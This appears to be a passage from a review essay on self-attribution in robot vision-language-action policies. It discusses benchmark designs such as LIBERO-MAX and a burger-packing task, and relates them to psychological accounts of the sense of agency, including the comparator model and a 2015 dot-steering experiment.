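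The policies have difficulty locating the real block, so despite its name, the benchmark doesn't measure self-recognition. When a robot pushes a block, the reflection also moves as expected from the command, so a correct comparison would treat the movements of both the block and its reflection as self-caused. The benchmark's scenes could still be used to test self-attribution, for instance if a recording replaced the live reflection.

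*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests how policies respond when something in the scene changes after they have started a task. These changes are external, so an attribution test would also need matched trials in which the robot causes the same change.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a task that almost provides such a pair. In training, a robot always began with two burgers on the table and packed one, then the fries. Policies came to treat a single burger on the table as the signal to pack the fries, without tracking whether they had packed the other. If a person took a burger away before the robot touched anything, the table would look the same as it does after the robot packs one. A policy that attributes the change correctly should still pack a burger. OpenVLA and π0 can't make this attribution, even in principle, unless the packed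 burger is visible in the image.

### Why self-attribution is not yet a sense of agency

In psychology, a sense of agency is the experience of causing events through one's own actions. According to the comparator model, this experience arises when predicted sensations match received ones. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019), in *A match does not make a sense*, argue that a match alone is not enough. A program can subtract a prediction from an image and output "equal" without representing that an action caused anything. They argue that a sense of agency also requires representing the action as one's own, perceiving the event and inferring a causal link between them. Adults may already have these other abilities, but researchers can't assume that infants or robots do.

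Others doubt that the sense of agency depends mainly on prediction, even in adults. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, find the comparator model unsatisfactory and distinguish agency over one's own movements from agency over outside events. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes a rival account, the theory of apparent mental causation, as one of the two most influential accounts. The title of a 2025 paper gives another alternative: *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*.

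*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants steered a dot into a square with two keys. In one condition, the computer secretly ignored wrong key presses, so the dot followed participants' commands less closely but reached the square more easily. Participants reported a stronger sense of agency in this condition, although they had less control over the dot. A detector that compared each command with the dot's movement would have correctly registered the loss of control. A policy that passed all three block setups would resemble this detector, so its success would not show whether it had anything like the participants' feeling of agency.
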